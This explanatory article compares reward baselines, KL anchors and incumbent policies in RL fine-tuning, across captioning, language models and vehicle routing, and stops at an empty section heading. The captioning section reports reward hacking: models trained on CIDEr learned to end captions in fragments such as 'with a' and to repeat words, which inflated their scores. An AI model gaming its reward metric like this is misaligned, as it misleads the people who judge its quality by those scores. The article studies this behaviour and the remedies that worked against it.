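# How baselines anchored to a reference policy shape conservatism in RL fine-tuning

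## What are a baseline, a reference policy and drift?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains an already trained model. A scoring procedure grades the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make outputs with high grades more probable. It is now a standard late stage in building language models, and researchers have also applied it to models that caption images, write melodies or plan delivery routes. The starting model is usually good at its task already, so engineers tend to keep an earlier version of it for comparison. They may reward new outputs only for how much they beat the old version's score, penalize the new model for moving away from the old one, or limit how much a single update can change the model. All three methods are reputed to make training conservative.

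In RL, the model is called a policy. Given an input, it assigns a probability to every possible output. For a language model, the input $x$ is a prompt and the output $y$ is a written answer, composed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling an output means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. The whole answer then receives a single number as its grade, called the reward $r$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two common sources for that number: a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

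The aim is to raise the expected reward. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 on which most current methods build, does so by following the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more probable, $b$ is the baseline, and $r - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage scales the move. With no baseline and rewards between 0 and 1, the updates push up the probability of every sampled answer with a non-zero reward, even a mediocre one. Good answers gain on mediocre ones only on average, over many noisy updates. Subtracting a baseline removes much of that noise.

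It does so without changing the average update. The baseline's whole contribution to the gradient is the expectation of $b\,\nabla \log \pi$, and if $b$ does not depend on which answer came up, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] &= b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \\
&= b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) \\
&= b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.
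\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the fact that the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. The third uses the fact that probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* that the argument still holds when $b$ depends on the model's parameters, since $b$ only multiplies the gradient and the algorithm never differentiates it. Their baseline is the score of the greedy rollout, the output produced by taking the most probable token at every step. The score of a frozen older model is also a valid baseline.

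### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards 1, 0.6 and 0. The baseline can be the mean reward, 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, or the reward of the greedy answer, B, which is 0.6.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage over the mean (0.5) | Advantage over the greedy answer (0.6) | Expected update, either baseline |
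|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.15 |

The last column assumes that the policy is a softmax, the function language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. Drawing an answer moves its raw score by the advantage times one minus its probability, and moves every other answer's raw score by minus the advantage times that other answer's probability. One draw in five is A, which under the greedy baseline raises A's score by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Draws of B have no effect. Three draws in ten are C, and each raises A's score by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The average change in A's score is 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.10. Under the mean baseline, draws of A, B and C contribute 0.08, −0.01 and 0.03 to the average, which also add up to 0.10.

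Under the greedy baseline, drawing B changes nothing, because B is the greedy answer and its reward equals the baseline. B's raw score still rises by 0.05 on average, because draws of C shift probability away from C and part of it goes to B. In general, the average change in an answer's raw score is its probability times the gap between its reward and the mean reward, regardless of the baseline. An algorithm that "trains the model to beat its greedy answer" therefore makes the same update, on average, as one that compares answers with the mean.

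The choice of baseline does change how much individual updates vary around that average. The variance of a single update, summed over the three raw scores, is about 0.229 with no baseline, 0.074 with the mean and 0.081 with the greedy score. The mean is the best possible constant here only by coincidence. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that the variance-minimising baseline gives more weight to answers with large gradients. In language models these tend to be long answers, and since length also correlates with reward, the mean may be far from the best choice.

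Baselines also differ in how much computation they require. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) compares the two most common sources of a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a second network about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward, the group-mean baseline. This avoids the second network but requires more samples per prompt. When Choi and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, drawing eight per prompt gave consistently noisier gradients than drawing one, because the batch then covered an eighth as many prompts.

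### When the proof fails

The first line of the proof takes $b$ outside the sum, which is valid only if $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. In the extreme case where each answer's own reward was its baseline, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

The group mean is a mild case of this, since each answer's reward is part of the average that the algorithm subtracts from it. The damage is harmless: Han and Hu show that, compared with a baseline that averages only the *other* answers, the group mean multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ answers. With eight answers the update is seven eighths as long and points the same way, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. (GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, a separate step that this equivalence leaves out.)

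Other violations are easier to miss. Choi and colleagues predict the baseline from the model's internal activations while it writes an answer. Using that prediction for the same answer would bias the gradient, so they sample two answers per prompt and compute each one's baseline from the other's activations. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), even the average score of the other answers depends on the answer being scored, because the training signal includes a comparison between sampled answers. The derivation has to replace the terms that depend on that answer to make the baseline independent.

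The proof also assumes that the answers come from the policy under training. Often they come from a slightly older copy, which makes training off-policy. The standard correction weights each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the copy that produced it, and the baseline still cancels if these ratios are exact. In practice, engineers truncate or clip the ratios so that a few rare answers with huge weights do not dominate the batch. Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update.

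The three-answer example shows the size of this effect. Suppose an older policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 produces the samples, so that the correct ratios are 2, 1 and 0.75, and the ratios are capped at 1.5. The expected update to A's raw score, which should be 0.10, becomes 0.060 with no baseline, 0.080 with the mean and 0.084 with the greedy score. Most of the error comes from the cap, but its size now depends on the baseline. Even with fresh samples, the proof covers only the average update. Real training uses a finite number of random samples, so the baseline can still have some influence on the path training takes.

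### Where an earlier policy can enter

A reference policy is a fixed or rarely updated policy, usually the model as it stood before fine-tuning, against which engineers measure the trained one. Drift is how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

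which is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when the new policy favours outputs that are improbable under the reference. If training moved the three answers from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the drift would be about 0.40 in natural logarithms. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the expected reward.

Clipping, the central device of PPO, works on a shorter timescale. It uses the ratio of an output's current probability to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once an update moves that ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

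An algorithm can use an earlier policy's score as the baseline, or its probabilities in the KL penalty or the denominator of the clipped ratio. Each use can involve a different earlier policy. In the version of GRPO that Lambert describes, the baseline comes from the current batch of answers, the clipped ratio uses the policy that generated the batch, and the KL penalty uses a frozen reference policy. Lambert says engineers commonly take one to four gradient steps before replacing the batch-generating policy, whereas the reference may stay the same for the whole run. Many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

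The score and the probabilities affect training differently. A baseline supplies the same number for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the average gradient. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio, so it does not cancel and changes the direction of training. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) likewise treats the variance of the gradient and the size of the step as separate problems, because a single update can move the policy too far and destabilise training even when the samples are fresh and the baseline is good.

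### Three meanings of "conservative"

In one use of the word, a conservative method takes small steps. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed "conservative policy iteration" as a remedy for a known failure. The older practice was to estimate the value of every action and then switch entirely to the policy that picks the best-looking ones, and errors in the estimates could make the new policy much worse than the old. Kakade and Langford mix the two instead:

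$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'.$$

If the candidate $\pi'$ chooses better actions on average than the old policy $\pi$ in the situations $\pi$ reaches, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement. At $\alpha = 1$, performance may drop sharply. The safe step can be tiny. For example, with rewards of at most 1, an average advantage of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9), the formula sets $\alpha$ at 0.0025 and guarantees an improvement of at least 0.00125.

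*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extended the guarantee from mixtures to general policies by bounding the KL divergence between successive policies, although the practical algorithm only approximates the one in the proof. PPO's clipping is a looser heuristic with the same purpose. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still had no version that kept its step-by-step guarantee under function approximation, which includes every neural network. Han and Hu also point out that the guarantee compares the new policy with the one that generated the samples. If the software that generates answers runs a slightly worse policy than the training software, an update can improve on the policy that generated the samples and still make the trained policy worse than it was before.

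A second group of researchers uses "conservative" to mean small total drift. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "conservative fine-tuning", trained a network on existing melodies and then used RL to teach it rules of music theory. They did not trust the rules to capture what makes a melody good, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and maximised the reward minus the KL divergence from that copy. The penalty was meant to stop RL from overwriting what the network had learned from data. One of the methods they adapted had used the same kind of penalty but anchored it to the *previous iteration* of the policy, which is conservatism in Kakade and Langford's sense. With a fixed anchor, the penalty applies to the total drift rather than to the change at each step. The difference is large in practice because small steps compound.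 If an answer starts with probability 0.2 and gains a factor of 1.2 in each round, it reaches 0.86 after eight rounds.

The strictest meaning of conservatism is never doing worse than before. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website without revenue ever falling more than 10% below its current level. At every moment, the learner's total reward must stay above 90% of what the default option would have earned. Their algorithm tracks the surplus above this threshold. If the default earns 1 per round, each round of using it adds 0.1 to the surplus, and an experiment that earns nothing subtracts 0.9, so nine default rounds offset one complete failure. The algorithm experiments only when even a pessimistic estimate leaves the surplus at zero or above. Wu and colleagues also prove that such a constraint unavoidably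 slows learning to some extent.

Later versions of the constraint differ in how much slack they allow. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies it to each round separately, so past surpluses cannot make up for a bad choice. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to settings where actions have lasting consequences. The learner needs extra caution there because an experiment may lead to a state from which even the old policy recovers badly. In this literature, the "baseline" is the old policy, which RL fine-tuning would call the incumbent, or the policy to beat. It is unrelated to the kind of baseline that an algorithm subtracts from the reward.

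Even with three answers, a policy can stay close to the reference and still earn less reward. Moving 0.1 of the probability from A to C causes a drift of only about 0.05 but lowers the mean reward from 0.5 to 0.4. The policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C has drifted more than eight times as far, yet it earns 0.78. So when engineers compare a model with its earlier self and call the procedure conservative, we need to ask which of three things each mechanism provides: small steps, small total drift, or a minimum level of performance.

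## How does training against a model's own greedy output work, in captioning and in language models?

An image-captioning model writes a one-sentence description of a photograph. Supervised training has two weaknesses here. The model learns to predict each word of a human caption from the human's earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Supervised training also maximises the probability of the human captions, whereas researchers judge captioning models by automatic metrics, which gradient descent can't optimise directly because they aren't differentiable. RL avoids both problems because the model trains on its own captions and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable.

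CIDEr, the most important metric here, breaks each caption into sequences of one to four words, gives rare sequences more weight, and measures the overlap with the captions people wrote for the same image (Wang and Chan, 2019, *Describing like Humans*). It is a rough proxy for quality. When Wang and Chan changed a reference caption about people playing football on a grass field to boys playing soccer there, the score fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

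Self-critical sequence training, which Rennie and colleagues proposed in 2016, starts from a model that has finished supervised training. For each image, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Sample a caption.
2. Produce a second caption greedily (the greedy rollout).
3. Score both captions with CIDEr.
4. Subtract the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's score, and use the difference as the advantage for every word of the sampled caption.

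Training updates the probability of each sampled word with the same rule that the previous section's example applied to whole answers. Suppose the sampled caption scores 120 and the greedy one 100. Every word of the sampled caption then becomes more probable, including words that added nothing to the score. If it had scored 70, every word would have become less probable. The greedy caption's score serves only as the baseline. It replaces a learned critic and requires one extra pass through the model.

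Giving every word the same advantage is crude, and Rennie and colleagues tried two refinements. The first gives each word its own baseline. The algorithm keeps the sampled words before that word, lets the model complete the caption greedily, and scores the result. The difference between this score and the sampled caption's score reflects only what happened from that word onwards. The second refinement also shortens the sampled part, drawing only a few more words at random before finishing greedily, which reduces noise but adds some bias. Neither brought a significant further gain in captioning.

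### How much the greedy baseline contributed

The experiments used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that each have at least five human captions. About 113,000 images were used for training and 5,000 for testing. In the like-for-like comparison, a simple model had a CIDEr score of 90.9 after supervised training. The score rose to 104.9 with MIXER, an RL method from 2015 with a learned baseline, and to 106.3 with self-critical training.

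Most of that improvement came from optimising the metric rather than from the greedy baseline. MIXER with its baseline removed still reached 101.9, a gain of 11.0 of the 15.4 points. With a stronger model and four runs per method, REINFORCE averaged 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy one.

On the official MSCOCO test server, an ensemble of four self-critically trained models raised the best score from 104.9 to 114.7. In the researchers' own tests, an ensemble of this kind scored 102.0 before RL, 116.8 after RL with the greedy baseline, and 116.6 after RL with a learned baseline. The greedy baseline's main advantage was that it did about as well as a learned one, or slightly better, without anything extra to train.

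Rennie and colleagues also argue that the method forces the model to improve under greedy decoding, since that is the output it has to beat. In their results, greedy decoding did become almost as good as a wider search for probable captions. For the simple model, such a search raised the score from 90.9 to 94.0 before RL and made no difference afterwards. But the search also added only 0.3 points for the stronger models trained without a baseline, as expected in theory, because the baseline does not affect the average update.

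### An incumbent that moves with the model

In self-critical training, the baseline is the reward of the current model's own greedy caption. Each update changes the parameters that generate this caption, so the baseline changes during training. The supervised model only provides the starting parameters.

The three-answer example from the previous section shows how the baseline changes during training. At first B is the greedy answer, and the baseline is its reward of 0.6. Once training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A is the greedy answer and the baseline is 1. B's advantage falls from 0 to −0.4. No sample can have a positive advantage any more, and A's probability keeps rising only because sampling B or C lowers the probability of those answers.

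Comparing samples with the model's own greedy output provides none of the three kinds of conservatism: it does not limit the size of each step, limit total drift, or set a minimum level of performance. If a bad update makes the greedy caption worse, the baseline drops too, and captions that would have scored below the old baseline can now score above the new one. Researchers in vehicle routing partly address this by freezing the baseline model until a newer model passes a test. An engineer could also compute the baseline from a frozen reference model, which would keep it fixed for the whole run.

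### What optimising CIDEr did to the captions

Models trained this way learned to exploit the metric. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two captioning models self-critically and found that 46.4% and 43.7% of their captions ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a", which neither model had produced before RL. One such caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1 on CIDEr.

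When Guo and colleagues cut the fragments off, the better model's score fell from 105.7 to 100.8. It had scored 95.1 after supervised training, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from the fragments. On METEOR, another captioning metric, the trimmed captions scored 24.1, slightly below the supervised model's 24.8.

The greedy baseline could not prevent captions from ending in fragments. Early in training, a sampled caption with a fragment tends to score higher than a greedy caption without one, and so becomes more probable. Because the baseline comes from the current model, its score includes the bonus for fragments once the greedy captions end in them too, and well-formed captions then tend to score below it.

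The remedies that worked changed the reward or restricted the outputs. Rennie and colleagues report that the same fragments disappeared when the metric counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word. Guo and colleagues let the model sample only words that continued a sequence found at least five times in the human captions, which cut the choice at each step from over 9,000 words to 56 on average. That model scored 102.0 and produced no fragments. In 1,000 comparisons, people preferred its captions 400 times, preferred the ordinary self-critical model's 251 times, and rated the rest equal. Unlike the greedy baseline, this restriction is a fixed anchor, because the human captions do not change during training.

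Another form of the problem appeared in *CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021), where models trained self-critically to optimise the standard version of CIDEr repeated the same word several times to reach the length of the human captions. More recently, *CCCaption* (2026) rewards a caption for covering the facts in the image and stating only facts that the image supports, rather than for resembling reference captions.

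Captions also became less varied. Wang and Chan generated ten captions for each of 5,000 images and found that fine-tuning on CIDEr drastically reduced the model's vocabulary. Captions sampled for the same image were nearly always completely different after supervised training and almost always the same after RL. Variety can fall even when the preferred caption stays the same, as an example from Rennie and colleagues shows. Their supervised and self-critically trained ensembles both described one photograph as "a white bird flying over a body of water", but the average probability per word was about 63% for the supervised ensemble and about 98% for the self-critical one. That raises the probability of the whole nine-word caption from roughly 2% to 80%.

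Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since captions sampled from supervised models are often inaccurate. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) shows that lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices less random, is a simpler way to trade diversity for accuracy. Wang and Chan instead added the supervised objective back into RL training. The more weight they gave CIDEr, the more accurate and less diverse the captions became, and an intermediate weight came closer to human captions than either objective did alone. Here too, a second term tied to fixed data limited how far the model moved.

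### Replacing the greedy caption with an average

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, kept the procedure and changed only the baseline. The algorithm samples five captions for each image, and the baseline for each is the average score of the other four:

$$b_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j, \qquad K = 5.$$

Because $b_k$ leaves out caption $k$, it is a valid baseline. It also requires no greedy decoding, so training is slightly faster. To keep the comparison fair, Luo sampled five captions per image for the greedy version as well. The new baseline raised CIDEr for all four architectures:

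| Architecture | Greedy baseline | Mean of the other samples |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

In a longer experiment with five separately pretrained UpDown models, the average CIDEr gain was smaller, from 127.3 to 127.9, but every run improved. Luo measured lower gradient variance throughout. However, using only one extra sample as the baseline gave a lower score than using the greedy caption, 122.1 against 122.7.

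A short calculation shows why the number of samples matters. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the reward for one input. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, the average squared advantage, a rough guide to how noisy the updates are, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(b-\mu)^2\big].$$

For the mean of $K-1$ other samples, the last term is $\sigma^2/(K-1)$. For the greedy output, it is the squared gap between the greedy output's reward and the mean reward. The greedy output is therefore a good baseline only when it scores close to the average sample. Rennie and colleagues found that most sampled captions scored well below the greedy one at the start of training, and that gradients in the first epoch were much noisier than with a learned baseline. By this measure, Luo's results would fit a greedy caption that typically scores between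 half a standard deviation and one standard deviation from the mean, which would make it a better baseline than one random sample but a worse one than the average of four.

### From ReMax to group means in language models

The same two baselines later appeared in language models, as researchers looked for ways to remove PPO's critic. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used the greedy baseline. For each prompt, it samples one answer, generates another greedily, and subtracts the greedy answer's reward from the sampled answer's to get the advantage. The rewards came from a model trained on human preferences.

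Removing the critic cut memory use by about half. Generating the extra answer took less time than training a critic would have, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained about twice as fast as with PPO. In a test on a smaller model, REINFORCE without a baseline had very noisy gradients and improved the reward only slightly. The proof that the greedy baseline reduces variance covers only the case of two possible one-token answers, where the better one has a probability of at most one half.

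ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13, up from 0.27 before RL. ReMax's answers were longer, averaging 178 tokens against 132 for PPO and 90 for the starting model. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was also higher, at 6.15 against 5.30 for PPO and 4.68 for the starting model. On a separate set of 805 questions, GPT-4 as judge preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's 63.6% of the time, though their length may have contributed. Li and colleagues added a KL penalty against a fixed reference model to limit drift, which they did not expect the greedy baseline to do.

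In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) chose Luo's kind of baseline, under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). With four samples per prompt, RLOO beat PPO on all three combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred RLOO's answers to reference answers 77.9%, 43.7% and 64.1% of the time, compared with 67.6%, 29.2% and 32.0% for PPO. In the third comparison, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so that PPO run may have gone badly. Using four samples instead of two raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%.

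GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to solve mathematical problems, includes each answer in its own baseline and adds a further step. For a group of answers to the same question, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer receives it. With groups of 64, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. As with ReMax, a separate KL penalty kept the model near a reference policy.

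Suppose the model samples four answers to a question, one correct (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). The advantages are then:

| Baseline | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer, if it is wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Greedy answer, if it is correct | 0 | −1 |
| Mean of the other answers (RLOO) | +1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean, divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |

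The division in the last row is not a baseline, and it does not cancel out of the average update. It gives different questions different weights. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Dividing by it increases the weight of very hard and very easy questions. Leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the average update for the question then follows the gradient

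$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

instead of $\nabla p$. Under this objective, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% is worth almost twice as much as raising one from 50% to 55%. With graded rewards, the division also removes the difference between large and small gaps. Four answers scored 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 have the same advantages as answers scored 1, 0, 0 and 0, even if the small gap is only noise in the reward model.

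### Why group means took over

The ReMax and RLOO results are now dated, and they come from small models whose outputs GPT-4 judged. Published recipes have largely replaced the greedy baseline with the group mean. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in a 2026 revision, describes GRPO as the de facto standard for RL with automatically checkable rewards. In captioning, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) proposes GRPO as a successor to self-critical training, partly because sampling a single caption per image may limit diversity.

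Efficiency is probably the main reason. ReMax generates two answers per prompt but learns from only one, since the greedy answer serves only as the baseline. RLOO and GRPO learn from every answer they generate. Ahmadian and colleagues cite this as their reason for focusing on RLOO, although they did not test it against ReMax. Luo's captioning experiments are the clearest direct comparison, and in them the mean baseline worked better than the greedy one, provided there were several samples.

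The shift towards rewards of 0 or 1 strengthens the case against a greedy baseline, which can then only be 0 or 1 even if the model succeeds half the time. As the table shows, either the correct answers or the wrong ones have an advantage of zero, and the algorithm learns nothing directly from them. At a success rate of 50%, the average squared advantage is 0.5 with a greedy baseline and 0.29 with the mean of seven other answers. The difference almost disappears when the model is nearly always right. At a success rate of 90%, with a correct greedy answer, both figures are about 0.10.

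Choi and colleagues found that group means give noisier gradients when a batch covers fewer prompts. Group means still suit training in which engineers want many attempts at each problem anyway.

### When being less bad counts as good

Garg and colleagues object that comparing each answer's reward with the group mean can reinforce wrong answers. This happens when rewards are graded, so that some wrong answers score higher than others. In their example, a wrong answer has a reward of −1 and the group's average is −1.125, so the answer has an advantage of +0.125 and the algorithm reinforces it. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all answers were wrong and still had a positive advantage. This cannot happen when rewards are only 0 or 1, because a wrong answer never scores above the average.

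Garg and colleagues also object to the noise in small groups. The average reward of 4 to 16 answers falls below the true expected reward about half the time, and every answer in such a group then looks better than it should. They consider overrating answers worse than underrating them, because it strengthens whatever the model already does.

Their remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), sets a floor under the baseline:

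$$b = \max\big(r_{\text{min}},\ \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With a threshold of 0, the wrong answer in the example has an advantage of −1. Once the group's average rises above the threshold, CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO, and correct answers compete with one another. In the experiments, about 30% of samples used the group mean early in training and about 80% did so by the end.

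An answer can gain probability without ever having a positive advantage, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the model gives only two answers to a question, both wrong. X has probability 0.2 and reward −1, and Y has probability 0.8 and reward −2. CoRPO's baseline is always 0 here, so both advantages are negative. Draws of X lower its raw score by 0.16 on average, but draws of Y raise it by 0.32, because the probability that Y loses has to go to X. The net change is +0.16, the same as with a baseline equal to the true mean, −1.8. As long as the floor applies to every group, CoRPO's baseline is a constant, which does not change the average update. Any difference from GRPO must then come from other sources, such as random variation between batches, clipping or the size of the steps. Garg and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which baselines matter mainly because they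 control how aggressive the updates are.

To test CoRPO, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two proposed solutions to a problem was correct. They trained separate versions on coding and on mathematics and tested each on both. Accuracy, averaged over sixteen attempts per problem, was as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
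| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other one. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation and attribute it to learning more from failures. Early in training, positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, whereas under GRPO the two contributed equally. The evidence for better transfer comes mostly from the model trained on coding. When trained on mathematics, CoRPO scored 1.5 points lower in mathematics and 0.2 higher in coding.

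## What does routing gain by replacing the incumbent only after a significant win?

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The vehicle routing problem adds a depot and a vehicle of limited capacity, which has to return to the depot to restock. Exact solutions take much more computation as the number of stops grows, so researchers train neural networks to build good routes one stop at a time. RL suits the task because a finished route is easy to measure, and the reward is its negative length. In these benchmarks a shorter route is what researchers actually want, whereas CIDEr was only a proxy for caption quality. Routing therefore shows what an incumbent contributes to training when the model has no flawed metric to exploit.

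Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, trained such a network from random initial parameters. Their baseline is a variant of self-critical training in which the greedy output comes from a frozen copy of the best model so far, not from the current model. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Copy the untrained policy and freeze the copy as the incumbent.
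2. For each randomly generated instance (a set of points), sample a route from the policy in training and have the incumbent build another one greedily.
3. Use the length of the incumbent's route as the baseline, so that a sampled route has a positive advantage if it is shorter.
4. At the end of each epoch (2,500 batches), let both policies solve the same 10,000 separate instances greedily. If a one-sided paired t-test finds the policy in training better at the 5% significance level, replace the incumbent with a copy of it.
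5. After a replacement, generate 10,000 new test instances, to avoid overfitting to one set.

During the first epoch, the baseline is instead a moving average of recent route lengths, because this makes early learning more stable. The moving average is the same for every instance, while the incumbent's route length gives each instance its own baseline, which tends to be higher for harder instances.

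### How much the frozen incumbent helped

Kool and colleagues compared three baselines on 20-node travelling salesman problems, using both their own network (the attention model) and an older design (the pointer network). The gap is how much longer the greedy routes were than the optimal ones:

| Baseline | Gap, attention model | Gap, pointer network | Time per epoch, attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
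| Moving average | 0.95% | 2.94% | 4 min 20 s |
| Learned critic | 0.96% | 3.00% | 6 min 10 s |
| Frozen greedy incumbent | 0.34% | 2.46% | 5 min 30 s |

Repeating the runs with a second random seed gave similar results. The new network accounted for most of the improvement over earlier work, but the incumbent removed nearly two thirds of the remaining gap. In captioning, the greedy baseline had been only slightly better than a learned one.

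The comparison doesn't include a version that replaces the incumbent after every epoch without a test, or one that uses the current model's own greedy route. It therefore supports the greedy baseline as a whole but doesn't measure how much the significance test contributes.

The gap grew on larger problems, with greedy routes 1.76% longer than optimal at 50 nodes and 4.53% longer at 100. When the model sampled 1,280 routes per instance and kept the shortest, the gaps at 20, 50 and 100 nodes fell to 0.08%, 0.52% and 2.26%. The trained policy could therefore produce shorter routes than its greedy ones, but finding them took many attempts.

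The extra greedy pass adds 50% to the computation in theory, but added about 25% in practice. Since the incumbent stays fixed for a whole epoch, the software can compute the incumbent's routes in large batches, without storing the values needed to calculate gradients.

### What it takes to pass the test

For each of the 10,000 instances, the test takes the difference between the two policies' route lengths. If the differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

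$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = 10{,}000,$$

and the new policy passes if $t$ exceeds about 1.645. Suppose $s$ is 0.2. The standard error is then 0.2/100 = 0.002, and a mean gain of 1.645 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0033 is enough. Kool and colleagues' 100-node routes averaged 8.12, so this would be an improvement of 0.04%.

Pairing the instances makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by some instances being harder than others, which is most of the total. If each policy instead solved a separate set of 10,000 instances, and route lengths varied between instances with a standard deviation of 0.3, the required gain would be about 0.0070.

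With $s$ at 0.2, the chance of passing depends on the true mean gain like this:

| True mean gain | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −0.002 (the new policy is worse) | 0.4% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 26% |
| 0.0033 | 50% |
| 0.0066 | 95% |

Kool and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, with one test per epoch. If every test compared two equally good policies, about five would pass by chance. The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, and a policy that fails is tested again one epoch later on the same instances, so the chance of at least one false pass over a long plateau is much higher than 5%.

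Neither kind of error in the significance test matters much. A policy that passes by mistake is usually about as good as the incumbent, and so is the baseline it provides. A mistaken failure only delays the replacement, since the policy in training keeps its improvement and can pass later. A lenient test is tolerable because it affects only the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

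### What the gate leaves unprotected

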